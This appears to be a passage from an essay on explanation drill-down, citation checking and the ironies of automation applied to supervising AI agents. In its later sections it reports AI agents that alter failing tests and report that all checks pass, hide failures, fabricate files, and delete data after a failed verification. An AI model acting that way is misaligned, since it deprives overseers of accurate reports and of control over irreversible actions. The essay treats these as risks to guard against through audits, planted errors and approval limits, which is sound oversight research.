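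Before using the E-meter, people expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards they split evenly, 37 to 37, over which version they would use again, and they trusted the two about equally. Some found the colours distracting, although a questionnaire showed no difference in workload between the versions. The colours also exposed mistakes, and one participant remained bothered that the E-meter had marked "isolated", the most negative word in her text, as unimportant.

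Both versions used the same model, which only added up weights for 600 words. Yet 24% of the people who preferred the plain gauge said they did so because it took the whole context into account. The model couldn't do that, and these people had less information about the system.

In the second study, six of the 12 students saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student then tried to click it again, hoping for a fuller explanation. This led Springer and Whittaker to propose a button that reveals more with each press. The first press would show a one-sentence explanation, the second would show a few influential words, and later presses would add the remaining words and details of the data and the model. They did not test this design.

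They also suggest that people may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides possible errors, because it lets them form a rough idea of how the system works. That seems reasonable for a mood gauge, since people know their own feelings and little depends on the result. It would be dangerous for a threat label, because an analyst who sees no sign of a possible error will probably never press the button. The first layer therefore has to be short without hiding the reasons for doubt, as in "Threat: camera blocked, radar only".

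Commercial designers have adopted similar ideas. SAP's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a guideline for the company's business software, requires at least a marker on every AI result. Clicking the marker opens a short explanation, preferably with links to sources, the time of the calculation and the three to five most important factors. A further level gives full details, including performance and audit information.

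SAP advises against giving ordinary business users the link to this last level because they rarely need detailed analysis of an AI system, though it accepts that anyone might in a high-risk case. The restriction makes sense for model diagnostics but much less for the underlying records, because a loan officer needs to open the payment history to check the missed payment that decided the case.

### Three layers behind the marketplace alarm

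Preece and Cerutti propose to pack everything that different people might want to know into a single "explanation object". Each recipient then unpacks the parts she needs. The object has three layers, which they apply to the alarm about "violent" movement that turned out to be a dance:

| Layer | What it contains | In the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traceability | Links to the model's internal states | The movements, and the moments in the video, that most influenced the alarm |
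| 2. Justification | An account of how features of the input relate to the output | Why these movements, together with the chanting, suggest a particular activity |
| 3. Assurance | Grounds for confidence in the result, with reference to policy and the relevant concepts | Evidence that the system considered both harmless and aggressive explanations |

The layer numbering starts from the machine, so someone drilling down would usually read the layers in reverse order. A patrol commander might first ask whether the system had considered anything other than a fight. The liaison officer would go on to the justification, and an engineer who suspected a fault would want the traces.

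The links between the layers are the important part of the design. The system produces both the justification and the assurance after the fact, so either could be plausible but wrong. Traceability is supposed to link them to what the model actually computed. For a large neural network that link is fairly weak, because a highlight over a dancer's arm shows which movement mattered but not why the model associates it with violence.

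Assurance that a system has considered alternatives can mislead, because the system can consider only those it can represent. If "ritual dance" is not among its categories, it might report that it considered a fight, a riot and a robbery, and the commander would take this for a thorough search.

The recordings also belong in the object, beneath all three layers. The liaison officer recognises the dance from the video and the sound, so highlighted fragments might not be enough for her. She also needs the times of both recordings to check whether the sound and movement belong together.

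### Four layers behind a language model's answer

The same approach works for text. Suppose the loan officer learns that the applicant's payment was late because of a computer failure at her bank. She asks an AI assistant whether the lender's rules count it as missed. In this invented example, she can open four layers:

| Layer | What the officer reads | What she may discover |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "A payment delayed by a bank's computer failure does not count as missed." | Whether the answer addresses her question |
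| Cited passage | "Staff may disregard a payment delayed by a technical fault if it arrives within five days." | The assistant turned "may" into a firm rule and dropped the time limit |
| Full source | The whole policy, with its headings and date | The passage applies only to mortgages |
| Search and tool log | The assistant found six documents, opened two, and failed to open this year's amendment | A newer rule may exist |

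Each layer can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the one above it. An officer who stopped at the cited passage would catch the missing time limit. But because the passage is genuine and closely related to the claim, the officer would still apply a mortgage rule to a personal loan.

The passage roughly corresponds to Preece and Cerutti's justification, and the log provides limited traceability because it records which documents the assistant opened but not how the model used them. The software around the model can write the log automatically, so the log is a better record of the search than the model's own description, since reasoning traces can leave things out. The log is also the only layer that can show what the assistant never read.

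The lowest layer should be something that no AI system produced. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) presents mock-ups designed for staff who answer distress calls. In one, AI drafts a written account of a call, and the screen highlights the parts of the transcript that a given phrase is based on, such as "35FT F/V NO OARS" (a 35-foot fishing vessel without oars). In another, the transcript reads "no, ours" where the caller said "no oars", and an underline marks the words as uncertain.

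Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so an officer who checks the draft against it is comparing one AI output with another. She needs to listen to the audio to find out what the caller said.

The Coast Guard staff liked going straight from the generated text to the transcript. They also suggested removing the transcript from the screen during a call to reduce distraction and bias, which is a good reason to make it available on demand afterwards. The staff saw mock-ups without working AI, so their approval is evidence of demand, but the effect on their work remains unmeasured.

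### When a check is worth making

Drilling down takes time and effort. As with checking explanations, it is worth doing when the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times the harm from missing it, outweighs that time and effort.

Suppose the assistant's answers are wrong 5% of the time, a check finds 60% of the errors, and an undetected error causes 200 minutes of rework. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 minutes of rework. If the officer can check through a link in two minutes, she comes out four minutes ahead on average, but if she has to spend 15 minutes searching for the document, she loses nine. It therefore makes sense for her to check when there is a link and not when she has to search, even though both lead to the same document.

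The calculation also helps with deciding how far to drill down. Suppose the two-minute check consists of reading the passage and then opening the full source, and that the officer could go on to read the log:

| Step | Extra time | Extra errors found | Average rework saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cited passage | 0.5 minutes | 40% | 4 minutes |
| Open the full source | 1.5 minutes | 20% | 2 minutes |
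| Read the search and tool log | 3 minutes | 10% | 1 minute |

The first two steps save more time than they take, but checking the log does not. If the assistant's error rate fell to 1%, opening the full source would save only 0.4 minutes of rework and would no longer be worthwhile. Reading the passage would save 0.8 minutes and would still be barely worthwhile.

These averages don't apply equally to every answer. If the assistant failed to open a relevant document, the chance of an error might be 20% instead of 5%. Reading the log would then take three minutes and save four on average, and even the 15-minute search would be worthwhile, since it would save up to 24 minutes on average. The officer needs to know about the failure before she decides whether to look, so a line such as "one relevant document could not be opened" should appear beside the answer as well as in the log.

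The rule leaves out the consequences of rejecting a correct answer, and to use it, the officer needs some idea of how likely an error is. It also treats every answer as equally important. In a report with 40 claims, a two-minute check of each would take 80 minutes, so a reader would do better to start with the few claims the conclusion depends on. The software could help by marking them.

### What makes evidence checkable

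Quick access to the evidence is useful only if the evidence can show whether the output is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less for a single decision than whether a person can use it to check the result.

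In two examples, an AI explains its answer by highlighting text. The first AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. A reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. The second AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does praise the effects, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so nobody can verify the answer from the highlights alone.

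Fok and Weld compare cases where verification is easy to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like the routes through Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes.

A verifiable answer can help even when the AI is usually wrong. Suppose an AI picks the right answer from 1,000 options 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If she can always tell whether the AI is right, she can accept its correct answers and work out the rest herself. Her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Without a way to verify the answers, she would do best to ignore the AI.

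To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI explanations did better than either people alone or the AI alone. They did in the five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

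The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after seeing the results. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so they could easily have called an explanation verifiable because it had worked. The pattern also rests on only five successes. A better test would have independent judges rate each explanation's verifiability before the experiment.

Even good evidence may verify less than the user thinks. In a variant of the maze task that Fok and Weld imagine, the AI recommends the nearest of three exits and draws the route to it. The drawing proves that the route exists but not that it is the shortest. They expect that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three exits to verify that. Similarly, a citation can support the claim that a loan rule exists, but not the claim that no other rule overrides it, which is why the assurance layer and the search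 log are useful.

Failure to verify is ambiguous too. A claim may be true even if its citation doesn't support it, just as a maze may have a way out even if one route crosses a wall. If the officer finds that the passage is irrelevant, she must look elsewhere for evidence.

Some questions can't be answered by looking something up, such as whether the applicant will repay the loan or what the truck driver intends. Drill-down still lets the user check the facts behind a prediction, such as the missed payment or the truck's position, and that check may be enough to overturn it. The user still has to judge what the facts imply, and adding more layers won't change that.

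This uncertainty also complicates the idea of overreliance. Fok and Weld would judge a loan officer who follows an AI recommendation by whether the AI was more likely than she was to be right, given what she knew. They describe two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. If accepting a wrong output were always a mistake, the officer would be right to follow the recommendation once and wrong the other time, although she could not have told the cases apart. By Fok and Weld's standard, an officer who skips a search that takes 15 minutes but is worth only six has made a reasonable choice even if the answer turns out to be wrong, and the fault lies with the design that made checking so slow.

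### Whether people open the sources

In everyday web search, people hardly ever open the links in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked on a link in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one.

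Many of these searches were probably for trivial facts that nobody needed to check, and a loan officer has more reason to click than someone looking up an actor's age. Even so, a link catches few errors if people rarely click it. If people check 1% of answers and a check finds 60% of errors, checking catches 0.6% of all errors. An assistant that is wrong in 5% of its answers would still mislead its users in 4.97% of them.

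People who do click often find that the source doesn't support the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested several language models on medical questions. The cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement.

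These two figures suggest that unsupported statements tend to occur together in the same responses. If each response made five statements, and each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only about 17% of responses would be fully supported, but the actual share was roughly half. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the others in the same response.

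Assistants do little better with news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the rates may have changed, but users can't know by how much unless someone repeats the tests.

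Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted the answers more when citations were present, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Kim and colleagues found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings could hold if sources help only the people who look at them and reassure the rest. Adding links that few people open could then make people rely more on wrong answers, because someone who would have checked an unsourced answer may feel that a sourced one needs no checking.

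One remedy is to put the cited passage beside the claim instead of behind a link. The first check would then take only a few seconds, and based on the cost-of-checking calculation, more people would probably make it. Software could also compare each claim with its passage and flag poor matches, although the flags would be AI outputs too and could themselves be wrong. With either approach, designers should count how often people open the evidence and how often they then catch a planted error, because the number of citations on the screen doesn't measure whether people check them or find mistakes.

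### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so the Act would cover the loan officer's software. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the threat label at the base.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or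 override the output.

These duties have not yet begun. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. *The National Law Review* reported that month that the law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask for an explanation of a decision that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies if an organisation used the output of a listed high-risk system to make the decision, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The organisation must explain what role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The refused applicant might learn that a missed payment counted against her, and reply that her bank was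 at fault.

None of the three articles explicitly requires a path from each output to its evidence. A lender could plausibly satisfy much of Article 13 with a good manual, which would describe the system in general but contain nothing about this applicant. Article 14 requires more, because it is hard to see how the officer could interpret a refusal correctly, or know when to override it, without access to the records it was based on.

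American law has a test much closer to Fok and Weld's. Some software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA explains how it applies this statutory test in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the FDA recommended a plain-language account of the software's logic and data, along with relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs.

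This test decides which software is exempt from regulation, so it doesn't require every medical AI system to show its evidence. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption. The program that flags head scans is therefore a regulated device whether or not a radiologist can see the basis of a flag, and its maker can rely on test results instead of showing that basis.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for drill-down. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning says that the people who operate a system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, should be able to request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it. The designer has to fit the amount of detail and its timing to the task and to how urgent the situation is. Timing matters because a pilot who has ten seconds to act cannot use an explanation that takes a minute to open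 and read. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, is a step towards turning its guidance on trustworthy AI into detailed specifications.

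## How monitoring erodes awareness, from autopilots to AI agents

Displays, explanations and drill-down help only people who look at them, and people who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop looking. Engineers encountered this problem in aircraft and chemical plants decades before anyone supervised an AI agent.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. A designer who considers the operator unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and nobody has planned how those tasks fit together as a job.

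Taking over a process requires skill. An experienced operator can move it to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when he takes over, and he will find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from his own correction. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

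Taking over also requires knowing the plant's current state. In manual plants, operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. By the time they took over, they had predictions and decisions ready, which in Endsley's terms are levels 2 and 3 of situational awareness. An operator who has to step in without warning has only a few readings to work from.

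People are bad at the monitoring that is supposed to keep that picture up to date. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies by Mackworth (1950) to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

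In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit because its flaps and slats were wrongly set, and only one person on board survived. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports that the crew relied on a warning system that failed, and did not check the settings themselves.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company may install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, yet rely on human judgement to decide when the computer is wrong. When the computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person monitoring it can't verify each decision as it happens. They can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

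### Experiments on people out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that automated some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, they had to decide for themselves, and those with lower situational awareness took longer to do so. Intermediate levels of automation, which left people some control, preserved awareness better than full automation.

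The loss was greater for comprehension than for perception. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites the experiment as showing that passive monitors still know the basic facts but understand less of what is changing. A passive navigator might know, for example, that the car is on the ring road and that a bridge is closed, without realising that the planned route is now impossible. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a program choose a route don't have to connect the facts as they would if they chose it themselves. If that is right, putting more facts on the screen won't necessarily restore their understanding.

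Kaber and Endsley then varied which parts of a task the computer did. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Five appear below, each with a rough equivalent for a developer who uses an AI agent to write code.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | With a coding agent |
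|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | She writes the code herself |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | She writes the plan and the agent carries it out |
| Decision support | Both | Person | Computer | Both suggest plans and she chooses one |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | The agent plans and acts while she watches and can step in |
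| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | The agent does everything and she does not watch |

Thirty students played a game in which they tried to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They could not eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation handed control back to the student three times, for one minute each. In the other two, the researchers froze the game to ask SAGAT questions.

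Students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped carry out their decisions but left the strategy to them, as in batch processing, than when it also helped generate strategies. Whether the student or the computer selected the strategy made no significant difference. But more automation kept more boxes from reaching the centre, and students let the most through when they worked by hand.

A game with coloured boxes is very different from running a refinery or working on a large program, but the result still counts against having a person and a computer work out every plan together, because reading and comparing the computer's suggestions takes work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

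### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less its operators know about the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over. She later explained in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that "more automation" includes using it for more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels and over longer sequences of tasks. AI agents can increase all of these at once.

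Neither the conundrum nor Endsley's ironies of AI implies that better automation leaves people worse off overall. If a developer's new agent fails half as often as her old one, she spends less time on repairs overall as long as each repair takes less than twice as long as before, even if she has stopped following the agent's work.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues looked for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). With more automation, people performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but they had lower awareness and performed worse when it failed. Wickens calls this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

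In the 2014 analysis, the evidence for automation's benefit was clearer than the evidence for its harm. The average rank correlation with the amount of automation was about 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for awareness. The awareness result was barely significant (p = 0.049) in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, which is a reason for caution about systems that do both.

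Few of the 18 experiments resembled real work. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning reported a study of trained professionals in a realistic nuclear plant simulation, where software helped crews run test procedures. With more automation, crews handled failures no worse and scored better on the researchers' measure of awareness. They also doubt that the way the meta-analysis ranked levels of automation can support conclusions about performance or awareness.

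Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulated failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the support software kept working. Working software might be expected to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness measure tested whether crews knew which plant readings were important, but not whether they knew their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they were more out of the loop with more automation, and there may have been too few crews to detect a difference in performance.

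Most of this reply is convincing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to complex real work. A working AI agent may well help a developer repair a broken server, but the lumberjack effect predicts trouble when the agent itself makes the mistake. The nuclear study did not test that case.

### Why people stop looking

Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to a combination of poor displays, lapses of vigilance and loss of engagement.

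Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine, so the pilot did not realise what was happening. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual changes even while controlling them. A coding agent can similarly hide a problem if it changes a failing test and then reports that everything passes.

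Lapses of vigilance often come from distraction by another task rather than from boredom. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews research on automation and complacency, including an analysis by Debra Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. The most common error of situational awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. People often use automation so that they can do other things, so a designer should expect them to be doing those things when the automation fails.

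Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. In one experiment that Gawron describes, 40 students monitored an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at monitoring and at one of the manual tasks. Questionnaire scores were also closely related to how easily the students got bored and how often they were absent-minded in daily life. The questionnaire may therefore measure general attentiveness as much as complacency about automation. In another experiment, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

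Loss of engagement is the hardest of the three to prevent, because it can affect someone who is looking at the right screen. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2019) describe a driver who watches the road without steering as "on the loop", a state between controlling the car and having stopped monitoring. If Endsley and Kiris are right, this driver may understand less than she would if she were steering, even though she has not been negligent.

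### Supervising an AI agent

AI agents can now attempt much longer tasks than the programs in these experiments. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, rates a model by the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, with length measured as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that its current tasks can't measure longer times reliably. The agent may finish much sooner than a person would. Its user may then have to judge, in a few minutes, work that would have taken her two days and has perhaps an even chance of being wrong.

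Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. The agent has to read the old database, design the new one, copy the records, check the copy, change the programs that use the records, and delete the old database. If it deletes the old database before checking the copy, the mistake may be impossible to undo.

She can't rely on checking the result at the end. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is true of agents in general. An agent's errors can be costly or irreversible, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent while it works, and that person is usually also the user, who wants the job finished.

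An agent produces reasoning traces, plans, tool calls, error messages and new files faster than she can read them, whereas very little happened in Mackworth's vigilance studies. If several agents work together, they also exchange messages, and one may fail to pass on something that another needs. She is likely to miss an important event because it is buried among hundreds of others. Kaber and Endsley noticed that people monitoring automated plants also have less to do but often too much to watch.

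Agents commonly ask for permission before they act, which should bring the user's attention back at the right moments. But Mitchell and colleagues report that users get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is fatigued, just as agreement with a system doesn't measure awareness. If an agent makes 100 requests in a day and 99 are harmless, a careful developer will approve 99 and a developer who clicks without reading will approve 100.

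### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand their work to agents get less practice at finding evidence, considering alternatives and solving problems. They need these abilities to catch an agent's mistakes. People who use agents from the start may never acquire them. This is essentially Bainbridge's argument about manual control, applied to judgement.

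AI agents could create a feedback loop that a chemical plant did not have. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by how often users disapprove of the results. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it and the company counts that as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. A company that trained only on approvals it had independently checked would largely avoid it.

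Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so their case depends on the studies they cite. The most relevant is by Dhanorkar and colleagues, on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. As Mitchell and colleagues report it, these developers save time by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of parts of a program. They become distant from the code they have to review, and can struggle to find and fix even simple problems. They also rely too much on the agent for work just outside their expertise, such as code in a programming language new to them.

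Both shortcuts are sensible because a plan is much quicker to read than a record of every action, and most code that passes good tests probably works. But they fail when the agent departs from the plan or when the tests miss the case that matters. In the database example, the plan might say "verify the copy, then delete the old records". If the verification tool returned an error and the agent went on to delete the records, the developer who had approved the plan would wrongly believe that the copy had been verified.

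Some of the other evidence is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues quote developers who find the work "stultifying" or complain that they have to babysit the agent. These developers chose to describe their experience, so their reports can't show how common the problem is. People also judge their own awareness badly, as the comparison of self-ratings with objective measures showed, so the developers who have lost the most awareness may not complain.

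Another study found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is some evidence that they were doing less mental work at the time. The study doesn't show that the effect lasted or that they became worse at catching a model's mistakes. Writing an essay with help is also a different task from supervising an agent.

The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is therefore only partly well supported. Experiments on automation support the idea that a passive monitor understands less of the current situation, but they provide less evidence about whether months of supervising agents will damage a person's general judgement. Oversight itself is also only partly to blame, because skills decline when people stop using them. A senior developer who examines other people's code closely all day is practising a skill she needs for supervising an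 agent. She is at much greater risk of losing that skill if she only clicks "approve".

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The reply is reasonable, but an early study of new users could still exaggerate a difficulty that practice reduces. Checking this would require testing the same people repeatedly over months.

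The second objection is that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs will solve the problem. The paper agrees that these are necessary, but says that someone has to read them and that a plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong result. The experiments on explanations support the paper on this. Also, no interface can make up for a schedule that exhausts the reviewer.

The third objection is that better-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that people with conflicting needs will always disagree about some of an agent's actions. They also warn against relying on training from user preferences, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. If agents did become that reliable, it would make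 sense to reduce oversight where the evidence allowed it, because keeping a bored person in front of the screen as a formality would add little safety.

### Remedies during the task

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, some adapted from research on other kinds of automation and some their own. Few of the remedies that matter most for agents are supported by experiments with agents, so the case for them rests largely on analogy.

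Some of the best indirect evidence supports letting the user write or edit the plan before the agent starts. Kaber and Endsley's students dealt with more boxes when they made the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. A developer who writes "copy, verify, wait for my approval, delete" has had to think about what could go wrong and will know what to look for later. If the agent writes the plan and she merely has the option to edit it, she has much less reason to think and may start from its suggestion instead of forming her own. Asking her to commit to a plan first would counter this anchoring, but people disliked having to do this in the experiments on making users think first. It would also take time, so it makes more sense for a database migration than for correcting a spelling mistake.

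Even a good plan does not show what the agent did afterwards. Agents can therefore complete a related set of changes and present them together as a diff, a display that marks what has been added, removed or altered. The developer can then judge the changes as a whole. If she approved 12 edits one at a time, each might look harmless even though together they removed a security check. But a diff shows only changes, so it won't reveal a file that the agent should have changed but never opened. It is also useless for an action that she can't reverse, such as a permanent deletion, because she has to review it before it happens. The effect of batch review on awareness has not yet been established.

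Batch size matters too. Reviewing after every edit brings back approval fatigue, but if she waits for 200 edits, the agent may have built 190 of them on an early mistake, and she may be tempted to approve them all. A natural place to stop and review is just before a step that depends heavily on the earlier ones, such as switching the company's programs to the new database.

The most direct way to reduce fatigue is to require approval only for consequential steps. Suppose the agent makes 100 requests and the developer spends 20 seconds on each, about 33 minutes in all. If only five steps could do serious harm, she could spend four minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps are consequential. Deleting a database obviously qualifies, but changing one line in a settings file may be just as dangerous if that line controls who can read the customer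 records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting explicit limits on what an agent may do without approval, and software can enforce such limits even when the user isn't paying attention.

Some checks need no human judgement. Software can count the records in both databases and stop the agent if the totals differ. Bainbridge likewise argued that if a computer can work out the correct values in a plant, it should do the monitoring itself. The developer would still need to know whether the check had run, or they would be in the same position as the Detroit crew.

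The developer also needs to check the agent's account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures from their users by giving unsupported results, using a different source from the one requested or fabricating files. They propose audits that compare an agent's summary with the log of its actions. A summary that reads "all records copied and verified" is easy to catch if the log records a failed verification command, and software could flag many such cases. The comparison would miss an agent that misunderstood the task but reported its actions accurately, so the developer still has to compare the result with what she wanted.

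Another option is to make the agent easier to follow. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Few companies will want to slow down an agent they bought for its speed, but they could slow it down only for short, dangerous parts of a task.

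### Testing and keeping the overseer's skill

An organisation can test whether reviewers still catch mistakes by planting some. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or get more training. This tests directly whether reviewers notice errors, which an approval rate does not.

People lose attention when nothing happens, so designers often suggest making events more frequent. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid part of this problem if the organisation tells reviewers about the scheme, reveals each error after the review, and makes sure that none reaches a real system. Frequent planted errors could still make people too suspicious. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because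 a reviewer who catches an obvious typing mistake may not notice a missing database check.

Testing with only a few planted errors also gives imprecise results. If a reviewer catches eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. That is far too wide to judge her individually, so the results are more useful for assessing a whole team or comparing two interfaces. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of overseeing well.

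They also suggest watching for signs such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. This is easy to track but ambiguous, because a reviewer may speed up through carelessness or experience. Combining it with planted errors would help, since there is little reason to worry if her reviews get shorter but she catches as many of those errors as before.

Practice without AI addresses the long-term loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Practice is safer in coding than in flying, because a developer can work on a copy of the program. It should include finding faults, since working out why an agent's function fails is a different skill from writing one.

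Training can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also saw an irony in training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't apply. The most successful automatic systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work, but that expense is hard to justify to a company whose agent hasn't failed for a year.

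Breaks, changes of task and dividing a long task among several overseers all deal with fatigue, which practice can't prevent. However, each new overseer needs time to form a picture of what the agent has done, as Bainbridge's operators did before their shifts. Organisations can also change what they reward. A developer measured by how many changes she approves in a week has an incentive to approve them quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees the agent should not be the one who benefits when its work is approved.

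Even a rested, skilled overseer can't step in immediately. The developer may write excellent code by hand and still not know which records the agent has copied. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can override their outputs, but that power is of limited use if stopping an agent halfway leaves the company with two incomplete databases. The agent therefore needs points where it can stop safely, and the company must keep the old records until someone has had time to understand what went wrong.

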